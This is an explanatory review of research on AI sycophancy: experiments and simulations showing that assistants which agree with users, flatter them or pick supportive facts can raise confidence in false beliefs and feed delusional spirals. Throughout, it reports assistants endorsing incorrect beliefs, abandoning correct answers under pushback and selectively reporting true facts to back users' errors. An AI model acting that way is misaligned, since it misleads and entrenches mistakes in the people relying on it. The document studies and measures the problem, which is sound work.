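# Increased user confidence in false beliefs after an AI assistant endorses them

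## What is being measured when an assistant agrees with a mistaken user

People who tell an AI chatbot something false often get agreement, and may leave the conversation surer of the falsehood than before. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, ran an experiment with a chatbot on a game in which players see the numbers 2-4-6 and have to work out the rule behind them. Suppose a player guesses that the numbers go up by two each time, and puts her chance of being right at 60%. The assistant offers 8-10-12 as another sequence that obeys the rule. This fits her guess, so she raises her estimate to 70%. But the actual rule is only that all three numbers are even. The sequence 2-8-14 also obeys it, and would have shown her the mistake.

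An endorsement is a statement that the user's belief, answer or conduct is right, or a reply that offers only material in its support. It can contain no false statements. Sycophancy is a model's tendency, across many replies, to say what fits the user's beliefs or wishes at the expense of accuracy or independent judgment. An endorsement need not be sycophantic, since the user may be right. Confidence, which many studies call certainty, is how likely or how certain a person says it is that their own belief is correct.

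By endorsing a user's conduct, an assistant can contradict the user's stated belief and still tell them what they hoped to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they think they did something wrong and is told that they did what was right for them.

Training partly explains sycophancy. Developers collect human judgments of which replies are better and adjust the model toward the preferred ones, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that people in one such dataset, from the AI company Anthropic, were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, so training on those judgments rewards agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*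 (2026) cites earlier work in which some sycophantic behaviours grew stronger after RLHF.

### Whose mistake it is

In the guessing game, the user brings the error and the assistant endorses it. This was common in the models researchers tested up to 2025. Batista and Griffiths cite a study by Wang and colleagues in which seven families of models agreed with an incorrect belief 63.7% of the time on average when the user simply stated an opinion, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. Because the user holds the belief before the conversation, a researcher can ask how sure she is of it before and after.

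An assistant can also give a user a false belief they did not already have. For example, someone asks for the date of a treaty, gets a wrong one and believes it. The person had no earlier confidence in that date that the assistant could raise, so a study of such cases measures how readily people adopt a claim.

It can be hard to tell whether a user brought an error to a conversation or picked it up there, because people lose track of where their beliefs came from. Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, had students estimate the years of 100 historical events. Some students made their own estimate before seeing another person's, while others saw the other person's first. Both groups had the same information when they rated the accuracy of the other person's estimate, but the students who had seen it first trusted it more. Koehler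 and Beauregard's explanation is that seeing it first pulled these students' own estimates toward it, and because they thought their estimates were independent, they took the closeness as confirmation. The same could presumably happen to a user who absorbs a mistake from a chatbot early in a conversation, later states it as her own view, and has the chatbot agree with her. Unless the researchers recorded what she believed before the conversation, they would count this as an endorsement of her own error.

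An assistant makes a concession when it drops its earlier answer and adopts the user's after the user objects. The concession is false if the earlier answer was correct. Fanous and colleagues found that in 14.7% of cases, models switched from a right answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed. The final reply may be identical to one from an assistant that agreed immediately, but the user has seen this assistant disagree first and then back down. She could conclude that her argument persuaded it, or that it will say anything. Researchers cannot learn which from an experiment in which the assistant agrees from the first message.

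### What the studies record

Batista and Griffiths asked players to rate their confidence from 0 (certainly incorrect) to 100 (certainly correct). These ratings can be treated as probabilities, so a researcher with ratings from many questions can check, for example, whether about 80% of the answers rated at 80 are right. But in a game like 2-4-6, each rating applies to whatever guess the player holds at that moment. If the player changes her guess between ratings, the difference reflects her confidence in two different beliefs.

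Certainty scales that look similar can measure different things. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) put two certainty questions to people who had just decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger. One asked how certain they were that an amount within ten cents of their choice was their best decision, given their preferences. The other asked how certain they were that the right amount was above $1.50 rather than below. A person can be sure of the direction but unsure of the amount. Both questions also concern the final choice, so someone who dropped her first inclination because of the conversation can report more certainty than before, which is the opposite of entrenchment. And because her own preferences set the standard, nobody can call the extra certainty an error. Cheng and colleagues used a 1–7 rating of how far participants were in the right in a personal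 conflict, which combines a moral verdict with its strength.

Some measures combine confidence with accuracy. In *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition* (Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami, 2016), participants bet between 20 pence and £1 on each answer to a visual test, winning the stake if they were right and losing it if they were wrong. Someone who raises her stake on a wrong answer from 20 pence to £1 loses five times as much, so the total can reveal an entrenched error that a count of right answers would miss. But the total can also hide such errors when confidence rises across all answers. A person with six right answers out of ten earns 40 pence if she bets 20 pence every time and £2 if she bets £1 every time, even though the higher bets mean she is surer of her four mistakes. The total is therefore informative only alongside separate figures for right and wrong answers.

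On political and moral questions, researchers often record attitude extremity, which is how far an opinion is from the neutral point of the scale. Extremity is easy to confuse with confidence. A voter who moves from 6 to 7 on a seven-point scale of support for a policy has become more extreme but may be no surer than before, and another voter can be completely certain of a lukewarm opinion.

Conlon and Schwardmann's main measure was what people chose, in most tasks with real money at stake. Participants first said which way they were leaning, for instance toward sending a little money or a substantial amount. The researchers then calculated the difference between the two groups' average choices. If people leaning toward a substantial amount send $2.00 on average and the others send $0.60 (invented figures), the gap is $1.40, and an assistant that entrenches people should widen it. An advantage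 of this measure is that choices have more consequences for participants than stated opinions do. But a choice can change because the conversation provided new information, with no change in confidence, and confidence can rise without changing the choice.

Studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's scores typically vary, so that results from different scales can be compared. Cohen's d is a common version, and by convention a d of about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

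### The choice of comparison

Suppose that people rate their confidence in a mistaken belief at 60 out of 100. Those who then talk to an assistant that agrees with them rate it at 65, and those who talk to one that disagrees rate it at 40. Agreement accounts for at most five points of the 25-point gap between the groups, and disagreement accounts for the other 20. A report that agreement left people 25 points more confident than disagreement did would be accurate, but many readers would take it to mean that agreement added 25 points.

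Two more groups provide further comparisons. One has no conversation, and the other talks to a default assistant, meaning a model with no instruction to agree or disagree beyond what the task needs. All the figures are invented.

| Between the two ratings | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing assistant | 60 | 65 | +5 |
| Default assistant | 60 | 64 | +4 |
| No conversation | 60 | 62 | +2 |
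| Disagreeing assistant | 60 | 40 | −20 |

The same five-point rise is an effect of one point, three points or 25 points, depending on the comparison condition, which is the group the study measures it against. Effects vary as widely in real experiments. In Batista and Griffiths's game, players who got only confirming sequences gained 9.5 points on average. This was 4 points more than players with a default chatbot, 30 more than players who got sequences that contradicted their guess, and 66 more than players who got random sequences of even numbers.

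Comparing users who talk to an assistant with a control group that has no conversation measures the effect of the whole encounter. This is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to consult an assistant at all, but it doesn't isolate the effect of agreement, because the encounter also includes facts, time spent thinking and the effort of putting a view into words. These can have opposite effects. An assistant may flatter the user and also mention something she had overlooked, and the comparison shows only the combined effect. Some studies instead have the control group chat about an unrelated topic, which removes the effect of merely talking to a chatbot for a few minutes but leaves every effect of discussing the belief.

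Studies instruct the assistant in the sycophantic condition to agree with and validate the participant. Comparing it with a default assistant isolates the effect of that added instruction. A small difference between the groups is hard to interpret, because agreement may have little effect, or the default assistant may also have been agreeing with participants, so that both groups got nearly the same treatment.

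Comparing an agreeing assistant with a disagreeing one produces the largest measured effect but supports the narrowest conclusion. Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic replies with replies that did not take the user's side, and Conlon and Schwardmann correctly object that such a design cannot show how people would have judged or acted without an AI. When the user is wrong, the 25-point difference in the example still leaves her worse off, because an assistant that corrected her would have lowered her confidence to 40. But she is worse off because she wasn't corrected, so finding this difference does not show that agreement raises confidence.

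Confidence can also fall further after disagreement than it can rise after agreement. On questions with two possible answers, researchers sometimes score confidence as negative when a person switches to the other answer, so someone who starts at 60 on a 100-point scale can rise by 40 points but fall by 160. Jaquiery's thesis chapter *Psychology of advisor choice* reports an experiment scored this way. Average confidence fell after advice even though the computer-generated advisers agreed with participants more often than not. Jaquiery attributes the drop to the shape of the scale.

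### Agreement between people

In *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, Heath and Gonzalez (1995) had people discuss sports predictions and hypothetical dilemmas with others and then decide alone. The discussions made people more confident but did not make their predictions more accurate. Even participants whose partners all disagreed with them often kept their choice and lost no confidence. Heath and Gonzalez suspected that people became more confident because they had to explain their choices, and in a third study, people who built a case for their position alone also became more confident. A chatbot user who types out her reasons may likewise gain confidence whatever the assistant replies. Comparing her with people who had no conversation would not control for this effect, so experiments need a comparison group that writes down its reasons and gets no reply.

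Agreement does seem to matter beyond this. Pescetelli and colleagues had pairs of participants bet privately, see each other's answers and then place a joint bet. Agreement and disagreement moved the bets in opposite directions, by unequal amounts. This effect simply added to the effect of how clearly people had seen the target.

People have good reason to become more confident when someone agrees with them, provided that the other person judged independently. Suppose you and an adviser each get 70% of two-option questions right, and your errors are independent. You will both be right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. So when you agree, the chance that you are right is 49 out of 58, or about 84%, and your confidence should rise from 70%. When you disagree, the chance drops to 50%, so disagreement should change your confidence more than agreement does. If the adviser instead repeats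 your answer back, agreement is certain and carries no information, so your chance of being right is still 70%. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) make the general point in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* that agreement can stand in for accuracy when nobody reveals the right answer, but that it leads to too much trust if the two judges share a bias or the adviser tailors the advice to what the other already believes.

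A sycophantic assistant tailors its answer to the user's view. Shared bias is a subtler problem that would remain even if developers removed sycophancy altogether. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) argues that a person's confidence in an answer tracks how widely others share it rather than whether it is right. On questions that most people get wrong, the typical person is therefore confident in the wrong answer. An assistant that learned from what people write could well have picked up the same mistake, and would then agree with the user without tailoring its answer.

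People mostly don't discount agreement that is not independent, even when they are told how it was selected. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009), participants estimated the calories in foods, saw three other people's estimates and revised their own. The blog post *Echo Chamber Confidence* quotes the details. On half of the trials, participants read on screen that the three estimates came at random from a pool of 100. On the other half, they read that the estimates were among the closest in the pool to their own first estimate. Confidence rose only on the trials with the closest estimates, and participants also bet on their answers more often on those trials (58% against 42%). Yet their answers were more accurate with the random estimates, according to the conference abstract of the work (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2008).

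Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, found much the same with news. Their participants read articles about Japan's economy, four optimistic and one pessimistic, and rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the economy would keep improving. Compared with a group that read one article on each side, their ratings were 15 points higher when the four optimistic articles cited four different experts and 13 points higher when all four cited the same expert. The pattern held among readers who could name every source correctly, so inattention does not explain it. Readers might reasonably have assumed that four journalists had each vetted the expert, so the researchers repeated the study with essays by students who clearly could not have checked anything, and the gains were 12 and 11 points respectively.

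A user who knows that chatbots tend to agree may still gain confidence from the agreement and seek more of it. Jaquiery and Yeung had participants get to know two computerised advisers and then choose between them. Participants who learned the right answer after each question overwhelmingly chose an accurate adviser over an agreeable one. Those who didn't learn the answers tended to choose the adviser that agreed with them more, but their preferences varied widely when they had to choose between accuracy and agreement.

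## Why agreement can raise confidence without adding evidence

How much agreement should raise a person's confidence depends on how often the assistant would have agreed if she had been wrong. Suppose a user is 60% sure of an answer and could ask either of two assistants (all figures are invented). A discerning assistant agrees with 90% of users who are right and 10% of users who are wrong. Of 100 such users, 60 are right and 54 of them hear agreement, while 40 are wrong and four of them hear it. Since 54 of the 58 users who hear agreement are right, her confidence should rise to 93%. An agreeable assistant agrees with 95% of users who are right and 70% of users who are wrong. In that case, 57 right users and 28 wrong ones hear agreement, so her confidence should rise only to 67%.

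Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same figures in one step:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. The user starts at odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Agreement from the discerning assistant has a ratio of 9, which raises her odds to 13.5, a probability of 93%. Agreement from the agreeable assistant has a ratio of about 1.36, which raises her odds to about 2, or 67%.

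Her mistake is to treat the agreeable assistant as if it were discerning. Both send her the same words, so she can't tell from a single reply which one she has, and she may end up 93% confident when the evidence supports 67%. Disagreement, however, is informative from either assistant. It should lower her confidence to 14% if the assistant is discerning and to 20% if it is agreeable.

Real models have often been closer to the agreeable assistant. Wang and colleagues found that models agreed with incorrect opinions 63.7% of the time on average. At that rate, agreement could justify raising a user's confidence from 60% to 70% at most, even if the models agreed with every correct opinion. At the highest rate they found, 95.1%, it could justify raising it only to 61%. Questions about conduct have no answer key, but Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more than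 people did, even when the user mentioned manipulation or deception. A user who would get an endorsement either way can learn little from it about how she behaved.

### Examples that fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths model the guessing game, in which the assistant gives no verdict and only offers examples. The user has seen some initial data, such as the sequence 2-4-6, and spreads her belief over several possible rules. She tells the assistant one of these rules, chosen with probability equal to her belief in it. An impartial assistant ignores what she said and draws the next example from those the true rule allows. A sycophantic assistant draws it from those her stated rule would produce. In both cases she assumes that the example came from the true rule and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

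Suppose there are only two candidate rules (again with invented figures). The narrow rule allows ten sequences, each with probability 1/10. The true rule allows a hundred, including those ten, each with probability 1/100. The user gives the narrow rule a 20% probability and happens to name it. Any sequence that fits it is ten times as probable under the narrow rule as under the true one, so the first raises her belief in it to 71% and a second raises it to 96%. One sequence that didn't fit would have ruled out the narrow rule, but the sycophantic assistant won't show her one while she keeps naming that rule.

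Among 100 such users, 20 name the narrow rule, get a sequence that fits it and move to 71% belief in it. The other 80 name the true rule, and the assistant draws from the hundred sequences that rule allows. About eight of them get a sequence that also fits the narrow rule and move to 71% too, while the remaining 72 drop to zero. With 28 users at 71% and 72 at zero, average belief in the narrow rule is 20%, the same as at the start. With an impartial assistant, only about ten of the hundred users would see a sequence that fits the narrow rule, and average belief in it would fall to 7%.

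Batista and Griffiths prove that the average stays put for any set of rules. Write $p(h)$ for the users' belief in rule $h$ and $p(d \mid h)$ for the probability of example $d$ under that rule. Across users, the sycophantic assistant produces each example with probability $p(d) = \sum_h p(d \mid h)\,p(h)$, which is exactly how often the users expected to see it. This is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so it cancels when one averages the updated belief over all the examples:

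$$\sum_d p(d)\,\frac{p(d \mid h)\,p(h)}{p(d)} = p(h)$$

So the users learn nothing as a group, but each of them becomes surer. A user who keeps naming the narrow rule keeps getting sequences that fit it, and each sequence multiplies her odds by ten, so her belief converges on the rule she first stated. If she instead chooses a rule again each round, her belief still converges on one rule, though not always the one she started with. The users' average belief in any particular rule doesn't change, but their average confidence in the guess they stated rises, in the example from 68% to 89% after one sequence.

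A user who knew how the assistant picked its sequences would not change her confidence in her hypothesis. The assistant would have shown her a sequence that fit her hypothesis whichever rule was true, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

The result about averages depends on users naming rules in proportion to their belief. If they always named the rule they thought most likely, the group's average confidence could change too. A hundred users who each gave the narrow rule a 60% probability would all name it, see a fitting sequence and become 94% confident. People also tend to ask for examples that fit their guess when they have no assistant. Batista and Griffiths point out that this habit can be an efficient way to search and misleads mainly when the guess is a special case of the truth, as it is here.

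### A hundred rounds with an agreeing chatbot

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated much longer exchanges. They wanted to explain cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe.

Their simulated user is undecided between two hypotheses, for instance that vaccines are safe, which is true in the simulation, and that they are dangerous. Each round has four steps:

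1. The user states one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
2. The chatbot privately samples two facts. Each one points toward the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply is whichever report would most support the opinion the user just stated, true or not.
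4. The user updates her belief on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

The sycophancy rate, $\pi$, is the probability that any given reply is sycophantic. A sycophantic reply backs whichever opinion the user voices, so the chatbot has no bias towards the false hypothesis itself. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 sycophancy rates and counted how many users ever became 99% sure of the falsehood, which they call a catastrophic delusional spiral. Each report multiplies or divides the user's odds on the falsehood by 1.5, so she reaches 99% once she has heard 12 more reports for the false side than for the true side.

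Users of an impartial chatbot very rarely become sure of the falsehood, because that takes a long run of misleading facts. The rate rises with $\pi$, the probability that a reply is sycophantic, and is already significantly above the impartial baseline at $\pi = 0.1$. When every reply is sycophantic, half of the users end up sure of the falsehood and half sure of the truth, depending on the opinions they happen to voice early on. If a user says that vaccines are dangerous, the reply makes her more confident that they are, which makes her more likely to say so again.

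Some of this damage comes simply from false reports. To separate that effect from the effect of agreement, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up reports at random, regardless of what the user had said. It also caused spirals, but significantly fewer than the agreeing chatbot did at every rate above zero.

### When the chatbot may say only true things

To test whether it would help to stop the chatbot from making things up, Chandra and colleagues simulated one that could report only true facts but could choose which of the two to mention. Spirals became less common, but their frequency still increased with $\pi$ and was significantly above the baseline even at $\pi = 0.1$.

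A chatbot can reinforce a false opinion just by choosing which true facts to report. When the user voices the false opinion, an impartial reply supports it 40% of the time. A chatbot that can choose between two true facts supports the false opinion 64% of the time, because it fails to do so only when both facts point to the truth.

Chandra and colleagues used two facts per round for convenience, but with five to choose from, the chatbot could support the false opinion 92% of the time. With a large enough supply, it would do almost as well as a chatbot that invents evidence. On a topic like vaccine safety, where an assistant can draw on thousands of true reports, a ban on false statements might therefore protect users less than the simulation suggests.

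### When the user knows

Chandra and colleagues next gave the user a correct understanding of how the chatbot works, except that she doesn't know $\pi$. At first she considers every value of $\pi$ equally likely. As the conversation goes on, she estimates both $\pi$ and the answer to the question. If the chatbot agrees with nearly everything she says, she stops relying on it and her belief stays close to 50%. If it sometimes contradicts her, she infers that its replies are informative and moves toward the truth.

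The informed user, who knows about sycophancy, does far better. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, points out that the axis on the paper's charts runs to 60% for naive users and 1.5% for informed users. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, re-ran the simulation and found that knowing about sycophancy cut the rate of delusion from about 45% to effectively zero when the chatbot was highly sycophantic.

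Chandra and colleagues nonetheless stress that informed users remain vulnerable, because their rate of spirals is significantly above the impartial baseline when $\pi$ is between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the sycophancy becomes easy to detect and the rate declines. If the chatbot can also state only true facts, the rate is significantly above the baseline when $\pi$ is 0.2 or higher. Selected true facts mislead informed users more often than invented ones do, and Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selection is harder to detect.

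These findings are correct but easy to overinterpret. Someone who starts at 50% and has the right model of her source can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible. This limit follows from the rules of probability, whatever the chatbot does. Her risk can exceed the limit at some sycophancy rates only if it is below the limit at others. So the informed user's remaining risk is about the risk anyone accepts when acting on 99% confidence. Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter at scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people."

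They also compare the informed user's position to Bayesian persuasion, a result in economics. Suppose that 30% of defendants are guilty and that a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor commits to an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. It incriminates 60% of all defendants, half of whom are guilty, and the judge convicts all of them despite knowing exactly how the investigation works. The judge has all the probabilities right, and the prosecutor has only arranged for more defendants to reach the threshold for conviction.

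A user who knew exactly how often her chatbot agrees with her would still learn from it, mostly when it failed to support her. Suppose she is 50% confident in a belief and knows that the chatbot always picks the more supportive of two true facts. A supporting fact should raise her confidence to 57%, while a naive user would go to 60%. An opposing fact should lower it to 31%, rather than the naive user's 40%, because she knows the chatbot reports one only when both facts oppose her belief.

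An informed user who is skeptical of a very sycophantic chatbot avoids the falsehood but doesn't learn the truth either. Konigsberg added a listener who talks to the user afterwards and found that informed users passed on 85 to 95% as much distortion as naive ones. He measures distortion as the gap between what the listener ends up believing and what she would have believed if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. A user who learned nothing also adds to that gap, so the figure partly reflects missing knowledge and doesn't measure only the spread of false beliefs.

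### When the chatbot also provides real information

The simulation's settings imply that a naive user who is already convinced of the falsehood can stay convinced only if more than half of the chatbot's replies support it. Sycophantic replies always do and impartial ones do 40% of the time, so the sycophancy rate has to exceed about 17%. Below that, the impartial replies will eventually correct her belief. If the chatbot can't invent facts, the threshold is about 42%. Better evidence also raises the threshold. If each fact pointed to the truth 80% of the time instead of 60%, a chatbot that can invent facts would need a sycophancy rate above 37.5%.

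It's unclear which side of these thresholds real assistants fall on. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate $\pi$ at 50 to 70%, based on measurements by Fanous and colleagues. According to Batista and Griffiths, that study found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but a model gave up a right answer in only 14.7%. Neither figure measures $\pi$, which is the share of replies that an assistant selects purely because they support the user.

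The simulation also weights every report equally and treats each one as new information. But people have usually already thought of some arguments for their own view, and hearing those again should add little. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their default assistant gave 63% more arguments for a user's initial leaning than against it, yet talking to it moved people's choices away from their leanings on average. One plausible reason, close to the explanation Conlon and Schwardmann favour, is that the opposing arguments were newer to people than the supporting ones.

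### What the models leave open about real users

Both models show that a person can become confident in a falsehood without being lazy, biased or bad at reasoning, although people often blame the user. The models don't establish that real users go wrong in this way. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* makes the same point, noting that the simulation reduces complex beliefs to a yes-or-no question and doesn't show how often spirals happen.

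Chandra and colleagues go further and describe the ideal reasoner as an upper bound on how robust people can be, so if she is vulnerable, ordinary users must be too. This seems wrong for the naive user. She updates perfectly, but on a false assumption that she can never revise, even after dozens of replies that all match whatever she last said. A less perfect reasoner might become suspicious, barely listen, or lose interest after five rounds, and any of these would protect her. Real users also talk to other people. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, criticize the earlier models for leaving this out. They put their own simulated users in a social network, where a few well-connected people who learn the truth can bring the others out of a delusion.

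Other simplifications make the simulated chatbot look safer than a real one might be. Its sycophancy rate never changes. Ghosh and colleagues describe a model by Gallacher in which the chatbot grows more sycophantic as it satisfies the user, and beliefs spiral faster. The simulated chatbot also has no memory of its own replies. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed real conversations with delusional content and found that people influenced the chatbot strongly but briefly, while its influence on them lasted longer. The largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. In a real conversation, a false idea could therefore survive a period of doubt by the user, whereas the simulated chatbot would start agreeing with the doubt as soon as the user voiced it.

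Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them. According to Chandra and colleagues, both kept spiraling. Two cases prove little, and a suspicion is weaker than the informed user's full knowledge of how the chatbot works. But if people keep spiraling after they notice the flattery, the cause may be something other than a mistaken belief about the chatbot.

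### Wishful thinking, self-esteem and ease of processing

People may become more confident because they wanted to be right. Conlon and Schwardmann cite several experiments in which people gave more credence to good news than to bad. On this account, a user accepts an endorsement because it is welcome, but would check an equally unreliable reply more carefully if it disappointed her. Some users do seem to be this lenient. Chandra and colleagues quote one who had noticed the sycophancy and described it as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

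Agreement could also work through self-esteem, if a user who feels clever trusts her judgment more in general. Rathje and colleagues, whose study Batista and Griffiths cite, found that people rated themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic after talking to an agreeable model. In the real delusional conversations studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which validating the user's ego feeds the spiral. The self-ratings are limited evidence for this mechanism, however, because a perfectly rational person who took the praise as honest would also raise her opinion of herself.

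The third possibility is that a claim feels truer when it is easy to process. A chatbot can turn a half-formed idea into clear, fluent prose. In the same chat logs, 36.3% of chatbot messages contained a summary of what the user had said. Such a summary might raise the user's confidence even if it includes no judgment of the idea.

All of these accounts predict that a welcome, fluent endorsement will raise confidence, so an experiment that offers only that cannot tell them apart. They make different predictions in other situations:

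| What happens | Misjudged evidence (the Bayesian account) | Wishful thinking | Self-esteem | Ease of processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant endorses a belief that the user hopes is false | Confidence rises | Little or no rise | Confidence rises | Confidence rises |
| It praises the user for something unrelated | No rise | No rise | Confidence rises | No rise |
| It restates the belief clearly without judging it | No rise | No rise | No rise | Confidence rises |
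| It endorses the belief, and the user knows that it agrees with everyone | No rise | Some rise may remain | Some rise may remain | Confidence rises |

The last row is the most direct test of the Bayesian account because it is the only one where the whole effect depends on what the user believes about the agreement rate. Researchers could show people a record in which an assistant agreed with 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, and check that they understood it. They could then test whether someone who was 60% confident in an answer rises only to about 67% when the assistant agrees.

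The closest existing evidence, the calorie experiment by Yaniv and colleagues, goes against the simplest Bayesian explanation, because participants gained confidence from opinions they knew had been selected to agree with theirs. Wishful thinking is a poor explanation, since few people care how many calories a food has. Ease of processing could explain the result, or people may know how the evidence was selected but fail to take that into account when they judge. If chatbot users do the same, warning them about sycophancy will help much less than it helps the informed user in the simulation, who always applies what she knows.

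## Experiments in which the belief can be checked

Batista and Griffiths tested their model by having 557 people play the number game with an assistant. The game has a right answer, so they could tell whether a player was growing more confident in a mistake. This usually isn't possible in studies of political opinions and personal conflicts.

The game took about five minutes and had three rounds. In each round, the player saw a sequence, typed her guess about the rule and rated her confidence in it out of 100. The first sequence was 2-4-6, and an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the rest. The correct rule was "all even".

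Each player used one of five versions of the assistant. The confirming version picked sequences that fit the player's guess, and the disconfirming version picked sequences that did not fit it. The random version ignored the guess and took even numbers from a prepared list. The default version had instructions to run the game, and the flattering version had instructions to praise the player's thinking and make her feel intelligent. Neither of these two had instructions about which sequences to show.

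| Version of the assistant | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 |

With the flattering version, 11.8% of players found the rule.

Players who had the confirming version and never found the rule showed the clearest sign of entrenchment. They were still wrong at the end of the game, but their confidence was on average 10.5 points higher than after seeing 2-4-6 alone. Among players who had the disconfirming version and never found the rule, confidence fell by 15.8 points. This drop, which came when their guesses failed, accounts for 16 of the roughly 26 points between the two changes.

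The imbalance is greater in the comparison with the random version, where only about a seventh of the 66 points between +9.5 and −56.8 is a gain. The scale is part of the reason. Nobody can fall below zero, so players who lost an average of 57 points must have started at an average of 57 or higher. If the other groups started at about the same level, they had at most 43 points left to gain.

Some players also lost confidence even though they ended with the right answer. The published averages imply that players who had the disconfirming version and found the rule lost roughly 50 points of confidence. There were only about 14 of them, but a drop is plausible. A player who feels sure of "up by two" might see 2-8-14, abandon that guess and eventually write "all even" without much conviction. Her answer is now correct, but she is less confident in it than she was in her first guess. The average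 drop of 20.6 points therefore includes people who doubted a correct answer, so only part of it measures false confidence that a confirming assistant would have left in place.

### Was the default assistant really as bad?

Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default assistant inflated confidence about as much as the confirming one. In their equivalence test, they treated any difference smaller than 11.3 points as negligible. That margin is wider than the confirming group's entire 9.5-point gain, so an assistant with no effect on confidence would also fall within it. The better evidence is that players with the default version became 5.4 points more confident than they had been at the start, a small effect (p = .009, d = 0.24).

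The results on discovery are also mixed. The theory predicts a difference between the confirming and disconfirming groups, but their discovery rates did not differ significantly (8.4% against 14.1%, p = .143). The default group did worse than the disconfirming group, but the difference was barely significant on a one-sided test (p = .043). The strongest result was the difference between the default and random groups (5.9% against 29.5%).

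Random sequences helped more than sequences chosen to contradict the player, probably because a random sequence can rule out several wrong guesses at once. For example, 18-4-10 breaks both "up by two" and "even numbers in rising order", while 2-8-14 breaks only the first, so the player can switch to the second.

Players also discovered the rule less often with the default assistant than with the flattering one. Each group had about a hundred players, so the difference is roughly six people and could easily be chance. Still, it suggests that praise wasn't what kept people from finding the rule. If the default assistant was already choosing sequences that fit the player's guess, as Batista and Griffiths suspect, adding compliments would have changed little. They suggest that the assistant may do this because its training rewards agreement, or because it treats a stated guess as a request to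 verify it.

Of the players with the random version, 16.1% quit before giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% of those with the confirming version. People who found the game baffling may have left, which would distort the averages. But this can't explain the main result, because even if everyone who left the random group had kept their initial confidence, the group's average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points.

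A more serious gap is that nobody played without an assistant. Players stated and rated a guess three times, and some of the 5.4 points may come from doing so. Heath and Gonzalez found that explaining a choice can raise confidence without any agreement from others.

In Peter Wason's original 1960 version of the game, players proposed their own sequences, mostly ones that fit their guess. Batista and Griffiths's players could not propose any, so the experiment doesn't show whether the default assistant left them worse off than choosing their own sequences would have. An assistant that shows people what they would have looked up anyway misses a chance to correct them, but it may not add much to their confidence. Measuring how much it adds would require a comparison group that tests its own sequences.

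### Novices with an agreeable tutor

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied mistakes that get in the way of a practical task, unlike the abstract number game, where nothing depends on the answer. They gave 24 undergraduates two faulty programs and 10 to 15 minutes to improve each one with a chatbot's help. One program trained a machine-learning model to predict people's incomes, and the other trained one to predict the quality of wines. Each program had four planted errors. Every student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, in varying order.

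Before and after each session, the students rated 12 statements about the program, six true and six false, from −100 (sure it is false) to 100 (sure it is true). One statement was that the model does not overfit, which means learning the quirks of the training examples and then doing badly on new ones. This was false of the income model and true of the wine model. The researchers flipped the signs where necessary so that a positive score always meant a correct belief. A student who moved from −20 to −60 had therefore become entrenched, or more sure of a wrong belief.

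Students kept their wrong beliefs after using the sycophantic chatbot, but there is no good evidence that they became more confident in them. When students started out wrong about a statement, their scores improved after they used the less sycophantic chatbot (p = .028) but did not change significantly after they used the sycophantic one (p = .77). Neither chatbot significantly changed their confidence in beliefs that were already correct. Bo and colleagues write that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions, but their results better support the weaker claim that the sycophantic chatbot failed to correct misconceptions that the other one corrected. With only 24 students, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest rise in confidence.

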